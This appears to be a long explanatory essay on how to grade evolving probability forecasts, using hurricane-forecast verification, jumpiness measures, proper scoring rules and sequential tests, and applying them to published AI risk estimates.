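Early caution can be honest. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. A company that puts the chance at 1% should buy it, even though 99 times out of 100 the loss would not have happened without it. Counting those 99 cases as failed predictions would punish good decisions. Some safeguards also take so long to build that a company has to start before the evidence is strong.

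None of this requires a higher estimate. Suppose a company believes a risk is 0.5% but publishes 1.5% to be safe. A regulator who takes that as an honest estimate adds her own threefold margin and acts as if the risk were 4.5%, nine times the company's real estimate. If she learns to discount the company's figures, she will also discount a real alarm. Readers have the same problem with a rating chosen for its caution, like Anthropic's "low" in August.

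The remedy is to publish the probability and the precaution separately. A company might write: "We estimate a 0.5% chance of this event by the end of 2027. We are applying the safeguards we would use at 5%, because our tests could be missing something and the safeguards are cheap." A grader can then score the 0.5% with a proper scoring rule and judge the safeguards by their costs and benefits.

The company has to be careful about where it puts its uncertainty. Suppose it is 90% sure that its safety argument is sound, in which case the risk is 0.1%, and thinks the risk would be 5% if the argument is flawed. Its probability is then

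0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

and not 0.1%. Doubt about the argument belongs in the estimate. The precaution should reflect only how bad the harm would be and how much the safeguards cost.

The same separation lets a company phase in its safeguards over a year and still move its published probability from 20% to 60% on the day its belief changes. So the expense and confusion that can come from changing safeguards every few months are no excuse for smoothing the probability. Weather forecasters have similar worries about changing their forecasts too abruptly.

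Separate publication does less to reduce the pressure to stay below a threshold. If the published probability still triggers the expensive safeguards, the company saves money by lowering it. The company would lose that incentive if an outside evaluator's estimate, or a test result specified in advance, triggered the safeguards instead.

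## How do weather services grade forecasts they keep revising?

Weather services revise their forecasts several times a day and grade them mainly by scoring each lead time separately. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for each active storm every six hours, with expected positions from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares those positions with the storm's actual track and averages the errors for each lead time. Five-day forecasts are compared only with other five-day forecasts, so forecasters can't improve their scores just by forecasting later.

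The center's latest Atlantic results are in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Distances here are in ordinary miles, not nautical miles.

| Lead time | Forecasts graded, 2025 | Average error, 2025 | Baseline error, 2025 | Skill | Average error, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 215 | 23 miles | 48 miles | 52% | 26 miles |
| 24 hours | 191 | 38 | 103 | 64% | 39 |
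| 48 hours | 148 | 61 | 219 | 72% | 68 |
| 72 hours | 111 | 98 | 338 | 71% | 103 |
| 96 hours | 83 | 127 | 439 | 71% | 148 |
| 120 hours | 64 | 186 | 505 | 63% | 213 |

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which the official forecast beats it:

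skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Measuring skill against the baseline adjusts for how hard the season was. In 2025, the center's five-day forecasts of wind speed missed by an average of 20.4 knots, 50% more than in the previous five years. But the wind-speed baseline's error rose by 90%, because an unusually large share of the forecasts were for storms that strengthened very quickly. Skill therefore rose from 32% to 46%.

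The adjustment works less well at long lead times. From 1990 to 2009, the baseline's track errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the official errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues also think the baseline is less useful for judging a single storm than a whole season.

Over about two decades, the center's errors have fallen by about 75% for forecasts one to three days ahead and by 60–70% for those four and five days ahead. Its 2024 forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*). Its 2025 Atlantic forecasts set no records, but their errors were still below the five-year average throughout.

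Two of the center's rules make it harder to inflate a forecaster's score by choosing favorable versions or cases. When an unexpected change leads the center to issue a special forecast between the regular ones, it still grades the original. It also compares forecasters only on the same cases. For example, the two-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI weather model were off by an average of 48 miles in 2025, against 57 for the official forecasts of the same cases. Comparing the model with the official season average of 61 miles would have exaggerated its lead, because that average includes the first two storms, for which the model wasn't available.

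The center also grades probabilities by lead time. Every six hours, it estimates the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. In the Atlantic in 2025, the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but cyclones formed more often than the seven-day forecasts of 10–30% implied. The center issued 664 of these forecasts that season, but only 13 tropical storms formed and many of the forecasts were about the same few disturbances, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts of 664 separate events would be.

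### Honest, accurate and useful

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), and help someone make a better decision (value). Weather researchers now often use "consistency" to mean how steady a forecast stays from one version to the next, so "honest", "accurate" and "useful" are less confusing terms.

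A forecast can be good in one of these ways and bad in another. Someone who believes 30% and publishes 90% is dishonest, but will look accurate if the event happens. An accurate forecast may be useless. If a farmer covers her crops whenever the chance of frost is above 10%, improving a forecast from 60% to 80% doesn't change what she does. Murphy noted that the relationship between accuracy and usefulness isn't linear, and showed by example that dishonesty affects both.

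Steadiness from one revision to the next mainly makes forecasts more useful. The National Hurricane Center values it because it gives people a more stable basis for planning. But a forecaster who keeps her forecasts steady by reporting only part of the change in her belief is less honest and probably less accurate.

### How to measure jumpiness

Researchers have developed several measures of how much a forecast jumps around. In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson studied about two and a half years of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the UK Met Office. Both run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. They divided the average change between two forecasts made 12 hours apart by how much the forecast values varied across the map. They counted a change as a jump, or "flip", if it was more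 than half the typical size, and two jumps in a row in opposite directions as a "flip-flop".

The average of the ensemble jumped about as often as the single main forecast, but it flip-flopped less. Averaging therefore helped mostly with reversals.

Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Flip‐Flop Index*, proposed a measure that needs no cut-off for what counts as a jump:

index = (sum of all changes, ignoring direction − gap between highest and lowest forecast) / (number of forecasts − 2)

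*Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking software package scores, gives a worked example. Over a week, one forecaster predicts temperatures of 28, 25, 26, 20, 18, 23 and 21 degrees for the same day. The changes are 3, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 2, which add up to 19. The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is 10, so the index is (19 − 10)/5 = 1.8 degrees. Another forecaster predicts 28, 26, 25, 24, 23, 23 and 21. Her changes add up to 7 and the gap is also 7, so her index is zero.

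*Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the index's practical meaning with a picnic. Someone plans to have a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40% and to visit a museum otherwise. If the forecast goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30%, she changes her plans twice, and so does anyone else whose threshold lies between 30% and 50%. The index is 20 points, the width of that range.

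The index doesn't penalize a forecaster for making one large change and sticking to it. Going straight from 20% to 60% and staying there scores zero, just like getting there in small steps. But the index does reward smoothing when the news reverses. If an honest forecaster's belief goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20%, and stays there, her index is (80 − 40)/2 = 20 points. Someone with the same beliefs who moves her published forecast only halfway toward her current belief each time publishes 20, 40, 30 and 25%, and her index is 7.5. A forecaster who never changes her estimate gets a perfect zero.

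These measures treat each forecast as a single number, but an ensemble gives a range of possibilities. *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger, 2020) uses a measure called divergence to compare the full ranges. It starts with the average distance between a random value from the old forecast and a random value from the new one. It then subtracts half the average distance between two random values from the old forecast and half the average distance between two from the new.

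Suppose yesterday's ensemble had two members, putting a storm at mile 0 and mile 100, and today's puts it at mile 50 and mile 150. The average distance between old and new members is 75 miles. Within each forecast, the average distance is 50 miles, counting each member's zero distance from itself, and half of that is 25. The divergence is therefore 75 − 25 − 25 = 25 miles. If both members had been at mile 0 yesterday and at mile 50 today, the divergence would have been 50 miles. The same 50-mile shift counts for less when the earlier forecast already showed uncertainty.

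For the probability of a yes-or-no event, the formula reduces to the square of the revision, which Augenblick and Rabin add up in their test of movement.

Richardson and colleagues studied forecasts of large-scale weather patterns over the North Atlantic and Europe up to two weeks ahead. They found occasional large jumps between successive forecasts, and the biggest tended to come seven to nine days ahead. They also warned that an apparent flip-flop in one index may hide a more complicated change in the weather pattern.

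### Are steady forecasts more accurate?

Evidence from weather forecasting mostly suggests that steadiness is a poor way to judge a forecast's accuracy before the outcome is known. Zsótér and colleagues grouped ECMWF's summer forecasts by whether they followed zero, one, two or three jumps in a row, and found only a weak relationship with error. The spread of the ensemble was a much better guide, as forecasts were more likely to be wrong when its members disagreed widely.

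The results from Australia are mixed. In 2019, Griffiths and colleagues found that automated forecasts of the chance of rain were often steadier than the official ones, which meteorologists prepare by hand, but that the official forecasts of maximum temperature were steadier. For wind direction in southern Australia in winter 2020, the automated forecasts were steadier and slightly more accurate in the last three days. But neither steadiness nor accuracy guarantees the other. The scores tutorial builds two sets of 10,000 artificial forecast series with identical errors at every lead time, yet the index exceeds one degree in 19% of one set and 85% of the other.

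Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, tested whether the size of a jump between hurricane forecasts is linked to forecast error. They used 139 cases from 2019 to 2021, each with at least six successive forecasts of where a storm would be at a given time, from the ensembles of ECMWF, the Met Office and a US centre. The correlation between the size of the latest jump and the error of the new forecast ranged from about zero to 0.42, depending on the ensemble and the lead time. The correlation between ensemble spread and error ranged from 0.27 to 0.67.

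They also measured flip-flopping over each whole sequence, leaving out any overall trend. In two of the ensembles, sequences with more flip-flopping had slightly smaller errors (a correlation of −0.30), and in the third there was no relationship. Sequences with more total movement, including the trend, had larger average errors (correlations of 0.54 to 0.67), probably because a sequence that starts far from the right place has to move a long way to reach it. A large total movement may therefore show that the early forecasts were bad without showing that the latest one is.

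However, jumps were informative on average. The average divergence from one forecast to the next roughly equaled the average improvement in score, especially at short lead times. An honest forecaster's revisions should have this property, for the same reason that her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. But it held only across many cases, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular jump was an improvement.

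The typical size of a jump also helps people decide whether to act now or wait. The average position in a five-day ensemble forecast usually shifts sideways by 50 to 55 miles when the next forecast comes out 12 hours later. Alice needed this kind of information to decide whether to book her ski trip early.

### Why forecasters hold back

Weather forecasters admit that they smooth some of their revisions. Griffiths and colleagues reported in 2019 that forecasters are reluctant to change a forecast if they think they may have to change it back, because they believe the instability weakens the message. Hurricane forecasters call such reversals the "windshield-wiper effect", after a predicted track that sweeps back and forth across the map. In *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson (2024) cites research by Broad and colleagues showing that hurricane forecasters tend to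 adjust their predictions to limit this effect.

Their main reasons are credibility and the cost of changing plans. *Spare change*, a study of revised forecasts, notes that emergency managers often have to plan from early forecasts and then redo those plans. Richardson also cites a simulation by McLay in which a decision-maker who followed jumpier sequences of forecasts had the highest total costs.

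Holding back part of a revision makes forecasts less accurate on average. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for where a hurricane will come ashore moves 100 miles west, but she moves the official forecast only 50. If her usual error is 100 miles (as a root mean square), the missing 50 miles raise it to √(100² + 50²), or about 112 miles. Nobody seems to have measured the actual loss of accuracy across many storms.

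Moving only partway towards a new computer forecast can still be honest. Before Hurricane Laura reached Louisiana in August 2020, ECMWF's ensemble switched back and forth between the western and central Gulf coast, while the two other ensembles did not. A forecaster who gave each new ECMWF run only part of the weight could have been reporting exactly what she believed. She is smoothing if her forecast moves less than her belief has moved. If she fears having to reverse a change, her belief should already reflect that, since by the martingale property an honest estimate has no expected reversal.

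Cangialosi and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead were about as accurate as a leading average of several computer models, and changed less from one version to the next. So any smoothing probably did little harm to accuracy overall, although the official forecasts might have beaten that average if forecasters had smoothed less.

The public may also mind revised forecasts less than forecasters fear. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* describes experiments in which people decided whether to close schools because of forecast snow. Inconsistent forecasts lowered their trust, but inaccurate ones lowered it more. That favours publishing the full change in a forecast over hiding part of it.

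### How to grade a warning

A warning is a yes-or-no decision, so graders usually count hits, misses and false alarms. In an early example, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting programme in 1884 (described in Murphy's history of the episode).

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
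| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Most places have no tornado on most days, so these easy cases dominate the score. The same objection applies to a company that boasts of a long run of correct "no catastrophe" forecasts.

Graders therefore often leave out the easy cases. Finley detected 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%, and 72% of his alarms were false. The critical success index accounts for both kinds of error by dividing hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Finley's index was 28/123, or 23%. The National Hurricane Center uses this index for rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. From 2023 to 2025, its forecasters detected more of these episodes than the computer models did and had a higher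 index.

The index has a built-in assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Over many cases, a forecaster maximises it by warning whenever the probability is above *C*/(1 + *C*), where *C* is her index. If *C* is 25%, she should warn at 20%. But if a missed disaster does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the public would want a warning at 1%. A forecaster who serves the public well would get a poor index because of her false alarms.

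Warning time also matters, because a warning issued five minutes before a hurricane arrives counts as a hit but helps almost nobody. The center aims to issue hurricane warnings 36 hours before dangerous winds or flooding, and watches, which are a lower level of alert, 48 hours before. Earlier warnings give people longer to prepare, but they also cover more places that the storm will miss, because track errors are larger further ahead. A grader should therefore report detection, false alarms and warning time together.

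### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2017) showed that grading forecasts only when an extreme event has happened rewards people who always predict one, even under a scoring rule that would otherwise be proper.

Three hypothetical forecasters each give a probability of disaster every week for 1,000 weeks, ten of which have disasters. The first always says 100%. The second knows only the long-run rate and always says 1%. The third, who has skill, says 50% in 16 weeks, eight of which have disasters, and 0.2% in the others.

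| Forecaster | Average Brier score, disaster weeks only | Average Brier score, all weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 0 | 0.990 |
| Always says 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| Has real skill | 0.40 | 0.0060 |

The alarmist gets a perfect score in the disaster weeks but a terrible one overall. The skilled forecaster has the best overall score, but would rank below the alarmist in any inquiry that looked only at disasters. Such an inquiry is the most extreme form of the problem of outcome-dependent weights, because it gives quiet weeks a weight of zero.

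A grader can still concentrate on dangerous situations if she picks them using information available beforehand, such as by grading every week of hurricane season. For quantities like rainfall, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give more weight to extreme values. A grader might score the forecast probabilities of more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain and ignore lower thresholds. She would score every day this way, including dry ones, so a forecaster who always predicted extreme rain would score poorly on the dry days.

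The National Hurricane Center also leaves out some forecasts because of what happened later. It grades a predicted position only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the target time, which is one reason it graded 215 forecasts at 12 hours but only 64 at five days. That is reasonable for positions, since a storm that has disappeared doesn't have one. But you can't tell from the track errors alone whether forecasters predict too many long-lived storms.

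### What carries over to AI

Keeping an archive is the easiest practice to copy. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page provides individual forecast errors for the Atlantic since 1970. An AI company could keep every dated version of its risk ratings public and add corrections beside the originals. A grader of the company's judgement would score the originals, following the center's rule for special forecasts.

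Forecasting at fixed lead times would also help. If an AI forecaster revises an estimate for "by the end of 2030" every quarter, each version has a different lead time. The forecaster could also publish the chance that the event will happen within 6, 12 and 24 months of each report. A grader could then compare the 12-month estimates across reports, and many of them would resolve long before 2030.

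Each estimate would need a baseline. For a capability, the baseline might be that test scores keep rising at last year's rate, and for misuse, it might be last year's number of incidents. These would be rougher than the hurricane baseline, which is based on Atlantic storms from 1931 to 2004 and remains useful because storms still behave much as they did then. AI systems change so quickly that last year's rate may be a poor guide. Still, a forecaster who can't beat even a rough baseline hasn't shown much skill.

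People who grade AI risk assessments will have far fewer cases than weather services do. From 2020 to 2024, the National Hurricane Center graded 1,824 Atlantic track forecasts at 12 hours and 531 at five days. A company that rates four risks every quarter produces 16 ratings a year, all on the same four risks and often on closely related models. Sorting those ratings would leave very few to average for each lead time.

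A forecast also doesn't change a hurricane's path. It may prompt evacuations that save lives, but the center can still measure how far the predicted track was from the real one. An AI company that warns of misuse may add safeguards, and then nobody finds out what would have happened without them. The closest equivalent to the storm's track might be what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, which a company could forecast and test separately from any harm. But the company could change even that by altering the model's training in response to the forecast.

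## Can an estimate be graded before the event happens, or if it never does?

A forecast of when AI will gain a dangerous capability may take decades to resolve, but part of it can be graded much sooner. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance that the capability would arrive by today, and it hasn't, a grader can already score the 70% chance she gave to that outcome.

Suppose forecaster A gave a 30% chance that an event would happen by today, and forecaster B gave 5%. If it hasn't happened, A's log score is ln 0.70 = −0.36 and B's is ln 0.95 = −0.05. B scores higher because she gave a higher probability to the event not happening by today. The grader doesn't have to decide whether it will happen later or never, because the scores depend only on whether it has happened by today.

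### One term for each period

To score a forecast that keeps changing, the grader can divide time into periods. For each one, she needs the probability that the event arrives in that period if it hasn't arrived already. Call this *h*₁ for the first period, *h*₂ for the second, and so on. The forecaster's probability of getting through *n* periods without the event is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

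and its logarithm is a sum with one term per period:

ln(1 − *h*₁) + ln(1 − *h*₂) + … + ln(1 − *h*ₙ)

If the event happens in period *n*, the last term becomes ln *h*ₙ. Each version of the forecast supplies the values of *h* for the periods when it was current, so the grader can score each version on those periods.

Suppose A estimates a 10% chance per quarter and raises it to 20% after two quarters, while B keeps its estimate at 5%. The event happens in the fourth quarter.

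| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | |
| A's log score | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −2.04 |
| B's probability | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | |
| B's log score | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −3.15 |

After three quarters without the event, B led with a score of −0.15 to A's −0.43, but the event then put A well ahead. The grader can also score A's revision separately. Compared with staying at 10%, it lowered her score by 0.12 in the third quarter and raised it by 0.69 in the fourth.

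Each term belongs to a small question that closes at the end of its own quarter, so the grader can avoid the early-closing problem by adding the terms up. Dividing the total by the number of quarters the original question stayed open would bring the problem back.

The method grades a version that lasts one quarter only on that quarter. A forecaster could publish a careful 1% for the next three months and a reckless 60% for the next five years, then replace both before the five years ended, and the 60% would never be graded. To prevent this, the grader can keep scoring the old version after its author replaces it, and compare it with other forecasts made on the same date. The scores of successive versions then overlap, so she can't count them as independent evidence.

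### What the elapsed time can and can't test

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) solves it by cutting off the forecast where the observations stop, combining all the probability after that point into one outcome, and applying an ordinary proper scoring rule to the result.

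The score is proper only if the timing of the cut-off is unrelated to the timing of the event, after accounting for what the grader knows about each case. A date fixed in advance meets this condition, so a grader can safely publish interim scores every 31 December, but not whenever a frightening incident draws attention to the subject. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, describe high-risk patients who tend to both die and leave the study sooner. AI companies that stopped publishing risk reports as their models became more dangerous would distort the record in a similar way, because the companies still in it would be the safer ones.

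The interim score also covers only the period that has passed. Two forecasters who both gave the event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027 get the same score on that date, even if one expects it in 2028 and the other thinks it will probably never happen.

The choice of scoring rule matters more here than usual. Zobolas and colleagues show that a common version of the Brier score for survival data becomes improper when a study ends before everyone has had the event, and then favours forecasts that overstate the risk. They warn that the log score is not always guaranteed to be proper either, although in their simulations it behaved like a proper score and separated good forecasts from bad ones. The quarterly method above avoids this problem by treating "not yet" as one more possible outcome, which makes it an ordinary log score.

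### Why rare events take so long

Twenty quiet periods, as the earlier example showed, barely separate an assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% per period from one who puts it at 0.1%. Each period without a catastrophe multiplies the evidence for the lower estimate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To favour it by 20 to 1, the grader needs

ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996/0.00905 ≈ 331 periods

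which is more than 80 years of quarterly reports. If the 1% estimate were right, there would be a 96% chance of at least one catastrophe in that time.

A catastrophe would be only limited evidence about which estimate was better. It would favour the 1% estimate by 10 to 1, and if it came after ten years without one, the combined evidence would favour that estimate by only about 7 to 1.

More frequent reports wouldn't shorten the wait, because a month carries only a third of a quarter's risk. Adding more cases would help. If ten companies each had the same two estimates and their risks were independent, the wait would fall to about eight years. But AI companies train similar models in similar ways, so their risks are unlikely to be independent.

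### Comparing forecasters without a fixed end date

A grader who checks the record after every report will be tempted to announce a winner as soon as the gap between forecasters looks large. Doing so invalidates ordinary significance tests, which assume that she chose the amount of data in advance. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), each simulation tossed a fair coin 200 times and tested for bias at five points, using the usual 5% standard each time. At least one test wrongly found bias in 16.5% of the simulations. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, found that common tests for comparing forecasters can go wrong up to 15% of the time for the same reason.

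Henzi and Ziegel's alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose one forecaster says that the chance of a serious incident is 10% per quarter and another says 1%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets it all each quarter on the 1% forecast, at odds that would be fair if 10% were right. A quiet quarter multiplies her money by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and an incident multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. If the true chance is 10%, she breaks even on average:

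0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%, no matter when she stops. If she does reach $20, the grader has good evidence against the 10% forecast. Reaching it takes 32 quarters, or eight years, without an incident. If an incident happened in the tenth quarter, she would be down to 24 cents.

The logarithm of the gambler's money is the running difference between the two forecasters' log scores, as *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) points out. The forecasters can revise as often as they like, because each quarter's bet uses their estimates at the start of that quarter.

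In general, though, a win in Henzi and Ziegel's test shows only that the losing forecaster did worse at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test which forecaster is better on average. They calculate a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference in scores at every moment throughout the comparison, so the grader can look whenever she wants. They used it to compare the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The Las Vegas odds were better on average, but this took about 10,000 games to become clear.

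These methods generally need more data than a test with a fixed end date. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the grader can't simply multiply the results together when forecasts overlap, as when a company publishes a twelve-month estimate every quarter. She can instead keep four separate tallies, each using every fourth report, but this makes her less likely to detect a real difference.

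### Questions that resolve sooner

A grader can shorten the wait by asking about events that would probably come before a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first also gives a 40% chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack within two years, and the second gives 4%. If no attack happens in that time, the evidence favours the second forecaster's view of attacks by 0.96/0.60, or 1.6 to 1. If they were instead graded on an event that one put at 1% per quarter and the other at 0.1%, it would take 13 years without the event to reach the same ratio.

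But this grades only their forecasts of cyberattacks. A forecaster could be right about attacks and wrong about whether they lead to catastrophe, and two people who disagree about catastrophe may agree about every question that resolves soon.

Pooling many such questions can also reward the wrong skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* imagines 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but lowers their score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and looks better. A grader who cares about rare events should score them separately.

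A grader can also use near misses as a substitute for the outcome. If small accidents are common and a known share of them become disasters, the grader can estimate how often disasters happen without seeing one. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen.

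Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Two near misses a year would imply a 2% annual risk if one in a hundred becomes a catastrophe, and 0.2% if one in a thousand does. The number of near misses found also depends on how hard a company looks for them, so the most careful company could appear the most dangerous.

Conditional questions ask what will happen if some condition holds, such as a new law passing. The grader scores the answer if the condition is met and cancels the question otherwise. This keeps the score proper as long as the forecaster can't influence the condition, but readers can easily mistake the answer for an estimate of the condition's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives but might still expect more COVID-19 deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments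 are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Asking her to imagine that the mandate starts immediately, with everything else unchanged, isolates the effect of the mandate, but no outcome can then show whether she was right.

### Warnings that prevent their own event

Suppose a company will add strong safeguards if an outside evaluator publishes a risk estimate of 20% or more. The chance of a serious incident is 40% without the safeguards and 4% with them. Any estimate of 20% or more lowers the risk to 4%, and any lower estimate leaves it at 40%, so no single number she publishes can match the resulting risk.

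A grader who ignores this will reward bad advice. If the company adds the safeguards because the evaluator published 40%, and no incident happens, her Brier score is 0.16. A rival who published 5% on the same day gets a better score, 0.0025, although the risk would have stayed at 40% if the company had listened to him. An evaluator who cared only about her expected score would publish 20%, the lowest figure that triggers the safeguards.

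Choe and Ramdas's comparison remains valid in this situation because it allows outcomes to depend on the forecasts. But it compares the forecasters on outcomes that the warning influenced, so it can't show what would have happened without the warning.

The evaluator can avoid the contradiction by publishing both estimates, 40% with the present safeguards and 4% with stronger ones. If the company adds the stronger safeguards, the grader scores the 4%. The grader can test the 40% only if a comparable group goes without the stronger safeguards, for example because the company introduces them in one product before another.

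A forecaster whose predicted event doesn't happen could claim that the warning prevented it. To make that claim checkable, the forecaster should say beforehand which action would lower the risk and by how much. If nobody took that action, the forecaster can't credit the warning.

Forecasts that assume "no deliberate slowdown" of AI development have a similar problem, because fast progress may cause a slowdown. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a slowdown, a dangerous capability has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Governments would impose a slowdown in 60% of the fast cases and none of the slow ones.

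If slowdowns were impossible, the chance of arrival would be 50%. But among the cases in which no slowdown happens, most involve slow progress, and the chance is

(0.20 × 80% + 0.50 × 20%) / 0.70 = 37%

A forecaster who meant the first figure would look overconfident if a grader checked it only when no slowdown had occurred.

Forecasters should therefore say which of these they mean, and define a slowdown precisely enough that someone else can decide whether it happened. Otherwise they can blame any miss on a new regulation or a delayed data centre. They should also publish the chance of a slowdown (30% here) and the chance of arrival if one happens. If the chance of arrival after a slowdown is 5%, the overall probability is 0.70 × 37% + 0.30 × 5%, or about 27%, and the grader can score it whatever governments do.

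### Grading forecasters against each other

When no outcome is available, a grader can compare forecasts with other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues' reciprocal scoring divides forecasters with good track records into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and be accurate, the best way to predict their answer is to try to find the true one.

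People could also agree on an answer that takes no research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will do careful research, and expects careful research to lead to the same answer, the others have to do the research too to win.

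In a test of the method, 1,284 people answered ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group expected Brier scores, one expected to be compared with a panel of superforecasters, and one expected no score. The table shows the median forecaster's error, in standard deviations relative to the unscored group's average, so lower is better.

| Group | Error in the central estimate | Error across the whole range |
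|---|---|---|
| No score | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal score | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring for the central estimate and slightly worse for the full range. This is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show that reciprocal scoring works for AI catastrophes, because its questions resolved within a month and concerned familiar quantities.

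Karger and colleagues discuss four ways this scoring method could fail. Forecasters may adjust for biases they expect in the other group, ignore information they think the other group lacks, put in little effort, or collude with a friend in the other group. They suggest large teams as a remedy for missing information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams wouldn't help with an AI company's unpublished test results, which outsiders can't find. A company scored this way would score best by ignoring its private evidence.

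Both groups can also be wrong together. If everyone says 3% and the true risk is 0.1%, they all get perfect scores. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still think such methods are worthwhile, even if they improve forecasts only one to five years ahead.

Self-resolving prediction markets use a later forecast in place of the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which people forecast one at a time, after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else gets paid for moving the estimate closer to the final one. If the final forecast is *r*, a forecast of *q* scores

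*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*)

and its author receives this minus the score of the forecast she replaced. For example, someone who moves the estimate from 50% to 30% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 20%.

The last forecaster has seen the most information, so her estimate can stand in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else reports honestly, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly too. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and each have evidence that is independent of the others' given the answer. But people who forecast AI risk start from very different beliefs, and many of them read the same papers and company reports. The market also has other equilibria, including one in which everyone repeats the same number, though forecasters earn nothing in that one.

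There is little experimental evidence so far. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory experiment in which people traded in much the same way whether or not a real outcome would settle the market. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares a simple self-resolving market to a bubble with no underlying value. It also dismisses one apparent success, in which researchers used final prices to settle a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The traders had expected real outcomes to settle it, so their behaviour is weak evidence about markets that never have a real outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues call for their own design to be tested.

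### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They accept that forecasting such risks may be useful for research or private decisions. But governments that impose burdens on people owe them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of the usual ways to justify a probability works here. There are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. They argue that a good record on unrelated questions isn't enough, since we wouldn't believe an accurate election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

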